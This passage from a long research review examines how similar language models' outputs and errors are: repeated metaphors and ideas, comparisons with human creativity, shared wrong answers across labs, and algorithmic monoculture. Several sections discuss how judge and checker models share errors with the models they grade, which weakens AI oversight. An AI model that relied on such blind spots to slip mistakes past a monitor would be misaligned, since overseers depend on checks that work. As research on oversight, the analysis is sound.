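The effect on ideas was less clear. With the poet prompt, the share of answers expressing the most common idea fell from 39% to 18% on average. Part of that drop occurred because more answers fitted none of the counted ideas (roughly 40%, up from 20%). Among the answers that did fit, the most common idea's share still fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

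The rewordings also did little to make the models' answers differ from one another. By one measure, four of the five prompts made the models' average answers slightly more alike, while two other measures showed a modest increase in variety between models. A prompt that leads every model away from the river may lead them all to the same alternatives.

Deng and colleagues report a larger gain with a more elaborate method. They asked GPT-4o for fitness products and sorted the ideas into categories, which avoids the problem with the kettlebell and the jump rope. They gave each session the persona of an ordinary person, such as a student who loves Zumba. The model wrote short titles, revised them to be more different from each other, and then expanded them into full ideas. Combining personas with these steps produced the most varied ideas in their experiments, more varied than those of the human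 participants. They repeated the work with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of a single model's repetition therefore depends on how people use it. The experiment didn't test whether the same method makes different models' ideas less alike.

### What changed in the original paper

Jiang and colleagues have since revised some of the claims that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. The re-analysis quotes an earlier version, in which the metaphors about time "form just two primary clusters". The current caption instead describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still refers to two primary visual clusters. The new wording is easier to defend because it describes how the plot looks, but it doesn't mention that one of the two named images is rare.

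The current text also describes the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts as only a reference for the scale, and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". The paper therefore concedes the main point about its baseline but doesn't add a better one.

The conclusion about training is also weaker in the current text. The earlier conclusion was that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". The current one is that changes to sampling and similar methods are an important part of the solution, and that training is another part.

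The revised paper reports the same main similarity figures, and its abstract still describes a pronounced hivemind effect in which different models produce strikingly similar outputs. It doesn't cite the re-analysis, and Jiang and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply.

### Ten analogies from two domains

Analogies offer another way to count ideas, because each one compares its subject to something from a particular domain, such as books or rivers. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Grok 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model stories, literary metaphors and sentences from three existing datasets, and collected ten analogies for each text.

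Even when models were prompted for creative and diverse analogies, a model's ten answers fell into only about two domains on average. Grok 4.5 averaged the most, at 3.5, and the small model Qwen3-8B averaged fewer than two. GPT-4o-mini sorted the analogies into domains, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of the classifications they checked. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers.

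This is good evidence that individual models repeat themselves, because it counts domains and doesn't depend on a similarity threshold. But the number depends on how broadly the sorter defines a domain, and a model that compares something to two different rivers may still be making two different points.

Shen and colleagues compared models using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how much two collections of text overlap. Researchers originally designed it to compare machine writing with human writing. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72, which Shen and colleagues call an overwhelming overlap. Some other pairs overlapped less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

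The score of 0.72 has the same weakness as the original hivemind figures. Every model received the same source texts and instructions, so the outputs would overlap somewhat even if the models drew their analogies from different domains. Without a baseline for that overlap, the score can't show how often Grok and Gemini chose the same analogy. A count of the domains the two models shared would be more informative.

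### Which claims survive

The claim that a single model repeats itself is well supported. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average within-model similarity of 0.81 for their metaphor prompts, close to the original result. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.86 for 23 open-weight models answering 390 prompts in 13 languages. Shen and colleagues counted domains and found that the repetition extends to ideas.

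Different models also give the same leading idea on some prompts. The best evidence is the count of river metaphors, a result that held for two separate sets of models and doesn't rely on embeddings. But agreement varies widely even between one-word topics, so no single figure describes how similar models' ideas are in general.

On average, a model's answers resemble each other more than they resemble another model's. Davey and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.75 between different models and 0.86 within one. For the 12 metaphor topics, Schaeffer and colleagues' figures imply about 0.65 between models and 0.81 within them. Some of this gap may come from style. If a model always lists several metaphors, its answers will resemble each other more than they resemble those of a model that offers only one, even if both models start with a river. The gap therefore shows that using different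 models makes the text more varied, but not how many new ideas it adds.

The claim of two clusters is wrong, and the claim that only new training methods can help was never tested. The original study also couldn't show that models are less varied than people, because it had no human answers. Davey and colleagues had human answers, which were less alike than those of different models, with an average similarity of 0.66.

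## How varied models are compared with people

Homogeneity is comparative, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. People also repeat each other. If a teacher asked thirty pupils for a metaphor about time, several would probably choose a river, which wouldn't show that they shared a mind. The obvious comparison for models is a group of people who answered the same prompt.

### What a fair comparison requires

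For a fair comparison, models and people need the same instructions. Deng and colleagues note that researchers often give a model extra help that the human participants don't receive, such as a technique for producing more varied ideas.

Each person or model in a group should also count equally, ideally by contributing one answer. Fifty answers from one model are more like fifty answers from one person than like one answer from each of fifty people.

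The answers being compared should be similar in length and style, because embedding similarity partly reflects wording and format. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, and their ratings correlated with embedding similarity at only 0.42. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. It is safer to sort answers by idea, or to choose a task that leaves little room for style.

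Finally, researchers must compare the human answers with one another. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) didn't do this in *Echoes in AI*, a well-known study of repeated plots. They gave GPT-4 the opening of a Kafka story in which a stranger asks a policeman the way to the station, and in 50 of 100 continuations the policeman told him to take the second left. They then scored human and model stories by how often each part of the plot reappeared in continuations written by a model. Parts of the model stories reappeared often, but parts of the human stories rarely did.

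This shows that models seldom write what people write, but it doesn't show that people repeat each other less than models do. A hundred people given Kafka's opening might also send the stranger left. The study is better evidence that models resemble each other. Llama 3's plots were almost as common in GPT-4's continuations as in its own. Comparing them with GPT-4's continuations instead raised their uniqueness score by at most 1.6 points, while human stories scored over 6 points higher.

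### Seven models and 102 people

Wenger and Kenett (2025) met most of these requirements in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people, recruited and paid online, and to seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. In the alternative uses test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 words. In the divergent association task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

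The researchers embedded each participant's whole response to a prompt and calculated the distance between the responses of each pair of people and each pair of models. Distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a larger number means more variety.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.46 | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| Forward flow | 0.53 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
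| Divergent association | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| Alternative uses, one-word answers only | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the distances. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large. If the distances followed bell curves of equal width, an effect size of 2.2 would mean that a random pair of models was more alike than a random pair of people about 94% of the time, and an effect size of 1.1 would mean this happened about 78% of the time.

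Seven models form only 21 pairs, and many of them share a model, so the study's very small p-values overstate how certain the result is. Still, all three tests found a difference in the same direction. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised their average distance on alternative uses to only 0.58. Wenger and Kenett (2026) published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

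They also compared five versions of Llama with the seven unrelated models, using ten objects. The average distances were almost identical, at 0.441 and 0.445. These are too few models to reveal a modest difference, but the result gives no sign that using models from different companies added much variety on this test.

### Good answers from a narrow group

Wenger and Kenett also scored each response for originality, using distances in meaning within the response or between it and the prompt. Models scored slightly higher than people on alternative uses (0.71 against 0.70), clearly higher on divergent association (0.80 against 0.75) and lower on forward flow (0.60 against 0.64).

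Models can each get a high score individually even if their answers don't vary at all. Suppose every model answers the divergent association task with the same ten unrelated words. Each model would get an excellent score, but asking a second one would add no new words. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite a study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists.

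Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found the same combination in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. They compared students' ideas for new products costing under $50 with GPT-4's, and asked potential customers how likely they would be to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%, but as a set they were more alike than the students' ideas. The researchers also found lower diversity in data from three other studies, with effects ranging from small to very large. A company that needs one good product may therefore benefit from asking a model, but if its competitors do the same, they may all end up with similar products.

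Claims that models are more creative than people usually concern single answers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), Huang, Liu and Yang report that models outscore the average person on tests of divergent thinking in most independent comparisons, although the best human scorers still do better. Such results are compatible with a finding that groups of models give a narrower range of answers than groups of people.

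### Stories from the same Reddit prompts

Creativity tests are short and artificial, so D K and Hatzel (2026) compared whole stories in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each. Each human story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two writers for each prompt had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so one was less likely to have read the other's story first. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories for every prompt.

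Scoring a story's creativity is difficult, so the researchers asked judges the simpler question of which of two stories had a narrative more similar to a reference story's. All three stories came from the same prompt. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed on 86%. The most relevant sets offered a choice between a human story and a model's story.

| Reference story | Number of sets | How often judges chose the model's story |
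|---|---|---|
| By the same model | 7 | 100% |
| By a different model | 28 | 91% |
| By a person | 11 | 73% |

The last row is the most surprising, because it suggests that a human story resembles a model's story more than it resembles another human story. This could happen if models write something close to an average story. If human stories were spread evenly around a circle and every model story were at the centre, each human story would be closer to the model stories than to two-thirds of the other human stories, even though no human story is at the centre.

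Eleven sets are too few to establish this. The judges chose the model's story in eight of them, and random choices would favour the model at least that often about one time in nine. D K and Hatzel therefore automated the judgements. GPT-5 summarised each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared the summaries. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time, and they applied it to 53,240 sets. When the reference was a human story, the method picked the other human story over a model's only 31% of the time. When the reference came from a model, it picked the human story 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model.

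When GPT-5 judged the stories directly, counting only its most confident answers, human stories were closest to each other in 7% of cases when the alternatives came from the four strongest models, and in 50% when they came from three small versions of OLMo. The small models' stories were also alike, but less like human ones. D K and Hatzel conclude that as models improve, their stories get closer to a typical human story without becoming as varied as those of human writers. They also had the models write in turn, showing each one all the earlier stories and asking it to be as different as possible. The models' stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled human stories.

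### Legal judgements expressed as numbers

A single-number answer has no style, so numbers are useful for checking the results for text. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models from six companies and to 500 people. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable amount, and the others gave the ideal one.

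The spread of the reasonable amounts differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions. The researchers also list the median absolute deviation, or how far a typical answer is from the middle one, for 22 questions. Models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 of these, equally spread on four and further apart on five. These results are much more mixed than those for creative tasks.

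On some questions the models hardly disagreed. Most gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of their answers were exactly $50, while a typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. The researchers suggest that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

The models' answers varied more than people's on how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, with a typical deviation of 60 days compared with 8. But the models' median was also much higher, at 90 days compared with 10, and relative to the median their answers were slightly less spread out. A randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human one 94% of the time. Models can therefore disagree with each other and still nearly all differ from most people in the same direction.

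Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers pooled the answers. Pooling shouldn't distort the spread much, because every model has equal weight. But it overstates statistical significance, because the researchers tested hundreds of answers from 26 models as if each came from a separate source.

### How much of the gap is style

If models share a way of writing, their answers may look alike even when the ideas differ. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) shows this directly. Some participants invented their own metaphors and then used a model to help explain them. Their metaphors were about as varied as those of people who had no help. But with the explanations included, their answers were clearly more alike than those of the unaided writers, because the model had made the wording more uniform.

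Style therefore widens the gap but doesn't seem to explain all of it. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers in their alternative uses test, the effect halved to 1.1, which is still large. In the divergent association task, everyone lists ten single nouns, so there is almost no style to share. Deng and colleagues sorted ideas for fitness products by market, the need they met and type of product, which gives 810 possible combinations. Ninety-nine people with ten ideas each covered 208 combinations, while 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o covered 89. The standardised gap was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as with these categories.

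The objection also depends on different labs' models writing in the same way. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models and found large differences in how the models open and close an answer and whether they use headings. The opening phrases of answers from two different models differed almost as much as those of two answers picked at random from the whole collection.

### Whether the people were unusually varied

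The writers on Reddit chose their prompts, so someone with no fresh idea for a prompt could skip it, while the models had to answer all 44. Readers may also have given more upvotes to unusual stories. Both effects would make the human stories more varied than if the writers had been assigned prompts.

This can't explain the other results, because the paid participants in the creativity tests and the fitness study answered whatever the researchers gave them. If any secretly used a chatbot, that would have made the human answers more like the models' and reduced the gap. Deng and colleagues excluded 22 of their 121 participants for spending too much time away from the survey screen. Wenger and Kenett compared their human answers with data from in-person tests taken before chatbots became common and found roughly similar variety.

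### Whether newer models are more varied

Wenger and Kenett's models date from 2024, but later models still give similar answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues gave the alternative uses test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On ordinary open-ended prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. They tested no people, but Wenger and Kenett, using the same embedding model, found a human average of 0.74 on their version of the test.

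In Deng and colleagues' fitness experiment, the first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one each for market, need and product type, so GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas fell into nearly the same categories every time.

Terwiesch and colleagues, by contrast, found that more recent models produced more diverse product ideas, although still less diverse than people's. Both findings may be right, because a model can give a more varied list when asked for many ideas and still begin every list in the same way. Qiu and colleagues found that individual models became more repetitive between 2024 and 2026 on most of the study's measures. Over the same period, different models grew further apart in wording and format, even as the overall meaning of their outputs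 became more alike.

### Asking for more answers

A prompt that asks for one answer may make models look narrower than they are. If a river is every model's first choice of metaphor for time, each will give that answer and leave out its alternatives. Asking for several answers should then reveal more variety.

In the fitness experiment, the first ideas from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 67% as many combinations as the first ideas from ten people. The figure was still 67% when all ten ideas from each session or person were counted. Within a list, people and GPT-4o added new categories at almost exactly the same rate. People covered more combinations because they started with different ideas, drawn from their own knowledge and experience, while every GPT-4o session drew on the same model.

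Personas can give a model different starting points. When GPT-4o was given personas of random ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, its 99 sessions covered 208 combinations, as many as the human participants did. Personas worked less well for metaphors in Dong and Yakura's study, which gave three models personas based on the age, education, first language and other details of its real participants. Even the most varied set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 75% of the diversity of people writing without AI. Higher temperatures increased diversity only up to a point, and the one setting that increased it further made about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words gibberish.

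The results may differ because of the task or because of the personas, since a campaign for libraries suggests more specific ideas than an age and a level of education. Both experiments used one model at a time. Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled product ideas from different companies' models, which they list among the methods that raised diversity almost to the human level.

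## Whether models make the same mistakes

When a question has one right answer, two models that both get it right must agree, so their agreement reflects accuracy more than similarity. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions. If each is right only half the time, both will be right on 25%. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of similarity, because a question usually has several wrong answers and two models that both err could give different ones.

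### Error agreement on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two leaderboards, public rankings of models tested on the same multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, Helm. For each pair of models, the researchers measured error agreement, which is how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

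| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Options per question | Average error agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 4 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 42% | 13% |

All pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM exceeded the chance level, which assumes that models pick evenly among the wrong options.

Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models, but agreement that close suggests that they weren't trained independently, even though they come from different companies.

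The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, from 1 to 10. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, then correlated these differences across pairs of models. The correlation was typically about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret because every comparison uses the same human rating. If the human was too harsh on one résumé, all the models will seem too generous on it.

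Correlated errors are also hard to interpret in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But the errors of two forecasters who know nothing and always say roughly 50% will correlate almost perfectly, because both will be about 50 percentage points too low whenever the event happens and about 50 points too high whenever it doesn't.

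### Wrong answers that attract everyone

Wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that a model that misses a question chooses one wrong option 75% of the time, another 15% and the last 10%. Two such models choosing independently will give the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.60. This is the Helm average, so one tempting wrong answer per typical question could produce the whole result, even if the models had no training in common.

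Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, measured how likely 189 models were to choose each answer option on 31,554 questions. In one question the right answer was "the Sun", but models with partial knowledge tended to choose "Saturn". The wrong options a model tended to choose depended so strongly on its ability that wrong answers alone ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full data, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Models of similar ability therefore tend to choose the same wrong options, whichever lab made them.

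People also choose some of the same wrong answers as models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared models with human test-takers on 502 reading questions. The wrong option models chose most often was also the one humans chose most often on 54% of the questions, compared with 35% by chance, so part of a wrong option's appeal comes from the question itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also attributes shared errors to attractive wrong options. When models got one of its legal questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

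Models can also agree because of habits unrelated to the question, such as favoring certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 small models and found that one, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali rotated the options, an apparent gap in knowledge shared by several models moved with the answer letter, so it was mostly a preference for certain letters.

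To correct for models' habits of favoring certain answer letters, researchers can compare one model's answers with another model's answers to randomly chosen other questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) did this for three models on questions about images. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the answers were shuffled across questions. Letter habits therefore explain little of that agreement, though tempting wrong options could still explain much of it. In a smaller comparison of GPT and Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that wrong answers matched more often than a similar baseline for the two smaller sizes of model, but not clearly for the largest.

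Why a wrong option attracts several models matters for theories about why models are alike, but it matters less to a user, because a second model that picks the same wrong option doesn't correct the first.

### Same lab, same architecture, same accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its error agreement when the others stay the same. Their estimates imply the following rates:

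| Pair of models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 62% | 46% |
| Same company and architecture, average accuracy | not available | 54% |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 74% | 45% |

On Helm, which includes most of the well-known commercial models, accuracy matters far more than company to how much two models agree on their errors. Two accurate models from different companies agree on their errors more than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture and company matter more. Many models there are adapted from others, so two with the same architecture often share a base model.

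The effect of accuracy has at least one benign explanation. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may choose these more often. When two models both rule out the implausible answers, they have fewer wrong answers left to choose from and are more likely to give the same one.

Later studies mostly use **error correlation**. This marks each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and correlates the two models' lists. It shows whether models fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. The correlation is usually a little higher within a model family than across families:

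- *SynthAVE* (2026) found 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them when models judged product data.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 0.53 and 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one.

How often two models are wrong together depends on their accuracy as well as on this correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each judge whether a claim is true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

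p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same 4% of false claims. That share rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, when they read each model's verdict from its internal states. They measured joint error rates of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. When they read the verdicts another way, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. In their tests, using a checker model from another family therefore gave little protection, and choosing a more accurate one would often have helped more.

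### A score that corrects for accuracy

Error agreement discards every question that either model gets right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their score is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

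To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. Then average over the questions. The expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give the right option, and m is the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as much as unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

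Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and always put all their probability on one option. Each gets 80 right. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on 7 of those 10, so their observed agreement is 0.77. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.653, so CAPA is 0.117/0.347, or 0.34. Two models with the same observed agreement but only 60% accuracy would score 0.61, because accuracy explains less of their agreement.

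CAPA can be positive even if the models share no peculiarities. For example, a test might have 50 questions that every model can answer and 50 on which every model guesses at random among four options. Two models will agree on all the easy questions and about a quarter of the hard ones, which gives a CAPA of 0.33. This agreement counts as similarity because the baseline is calculated as if errors were equally likely on every question.

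Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy, including in all 14 subjects of the larger question set. Another measure, based on the distance between the models' probabilities, showed no clear trend.

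To check whether difficulty was responsible, they split the questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was about the same at every difficulty level, and only slightly higher on the hardest questions. This suggests that mixing easy and hard questions isn't the main source of the similarity. But they averaged the results over all five groups of models, so the check doesn't show whether similarity still rises with model accuracy when questions are equally hard.

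### When one model marks another's work

Developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the model acting as judge had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked some of those models' correct answers wrong.

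Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as correct or incorrect without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between a model's score from a judge and its CAPA similarity to that judge averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. More accurate models are also more similar to good judges, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

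Goel and colleagues compare AI judges that favour models similar to themselves to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with the one it would have given, so it accepts any mistake it would have made itself. The study shows a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say that proving a cause would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

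### Newer and stronger models

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and on Helm they picked an option without writing out their reasoning. Stronger models that reason at length might make different mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses.

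| Judges | Accuracy on RewardBench | Error correlation on RewardBench | Error correlation on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 0.29 |

(RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF are collections of paired responses with a reference choice for each pair.)

The three leading models came from different companies, but all three were wrong on the same RewardBench items 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. Across all six strong models, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for two models from different companies and 0.40 for two Gemini models, so by this measure, coming from the same company did not make models' errors more similar.

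Each comparison has only one wrong choice, so two judges that both err must make the same choice. The study shows that strong models fail on the same items, but it can't show whether they would choose the same wrong answer from several. Hossain and colleagues also used the small models' errors to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation on RewardBench barely changed. But items that are hard for a weak model may differ from those that are hard for a strong one.

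Chen looked for questions that every model gets wrong and found 17 among 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). The 67 models came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The best model scored 84%, which seems low for current models on this set, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers.

The format of a question also affects how often all the models fail it. Chen tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and found no question that every model missed when the questions were multiple choice. With the options removed, every model missed the same 10 questions, according to a panel of five AI judges. In a large group, at least one model will usually guess the right letter, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps that all the models share.

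### Mistakes that may belong to the test

If an answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Errors in the key matter most when comparing accurate models, because such models make few real mistakes and the key's errors account for a larger share of their apparent ones.

Suppose the answer key to a four-option test is wrong on 5% of the questions, and two models give the same correct answer to all of those. On the questions both models really get wrong, their answers match at the chance rate of one in three. If the key marks both models wrong on the same 30% of questions, their answers will match on 44% of those questions. If it marks both wrong on the same 8%, their answers will match on 75%. Error agreement can therefore rise steeply with accuracy even though the models' real mistakes are no more alike.

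The same reasoning applies to the strongest judges in Hossain and colleagues' study. If 5% of the reference choices were wrong and each judge made unrelated errors on 3% of the items, the judges would have a measured accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.59, close to the observed values. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they ran this test on small models, which already get more than a third of the items wrong, so it is weak evidence about the strong judges.

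Two papers give some direct evidence of faulty tests. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same "wrong" option on 8.9% of the questions, about the same as the annotation error rate that an independent analysis had reported for that set. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked apparent errors in physics and separated the models' mistakes from those of the grader and the benchmark. In one example, an automatic grader had rejected a correct formula written in a different form. The paper concludes that leading physics benchmarks are close to saturated.

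Models can also be marked wrong together because a question is ambiguous, even when the answer key is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six GPQA questions on which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. In one, all four calculated an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models had made no error in chemistry, but all had assumed the same unit, as four chemists might have done. When a question has two defensible readings and every model chooses the same one, their agreement is more like giving similar answers to an open-ended prompt than like sharing a mistake.

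Faulty tests can't explain all of the agreement between models. In the example above, wrong answer keys raised agreement to only 44% for models that often err, well below the 60% average on Helm. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities, so there were no tempting options to choose from. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

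Some shared errors also consistently go in one direction, which random mistakes in an answer key wouldn't produce. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items, when fewer than one item in total would be expected if their errors were unrelated. About half of the confusions on those items came from models answering "contradiction" too often. This could still reflect a stricter idea of what counts as a contradiction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar one-directional pattern in grading, but couldn't separate the effect of shared training from that of unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

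The evidence that models from different labs share errors is strong for ordinary models on ordinary tests. It is weaker for the most accurate models than the high correlations suggest, because nobody has measured how many of their few remaining errors are real.

### One screening tool for every employer

**Algorithmic monoculture** occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that behave almost identically. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces and never breaks down.

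Two firms can be more likely to hire an outstanding applicant if they use separate recruiters than if they share a more accurate screening program. Suppose each firm hires one of five applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. The program ranks this person first 64% of the time and in each of the other four places 9% of the time. If both firms use it, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the outstanding applicant 73% of the time. If each firm instead uses its own recruiter, who ranks the outstanding applicant first only 50% of the time and in each other place 12.5% of the time, one of them gets this person 77% of the time, because the second recruiter judges the applicants independently and may choose the outstanding one when the first has not.

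The firms may still choose the program. If they hire in random order and one uses the program, the other gets the outstanding applicant 36.5% of the time with the program and 34.6% with a recruiter. The program is also the better choice if the rival uses a recruiter. Each firm therefore does better by adopting it, although the two firms together do worse when both adopt it.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss can be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

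Shared mistakes can also be unfair to individuals. An applicant whom one firm misjudges can try another, but this doesn't help if every firm's software makes the same mistake. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied whether shared algorithms cause the same people to be rejected everywhere, an effect they call outcome homogenization.

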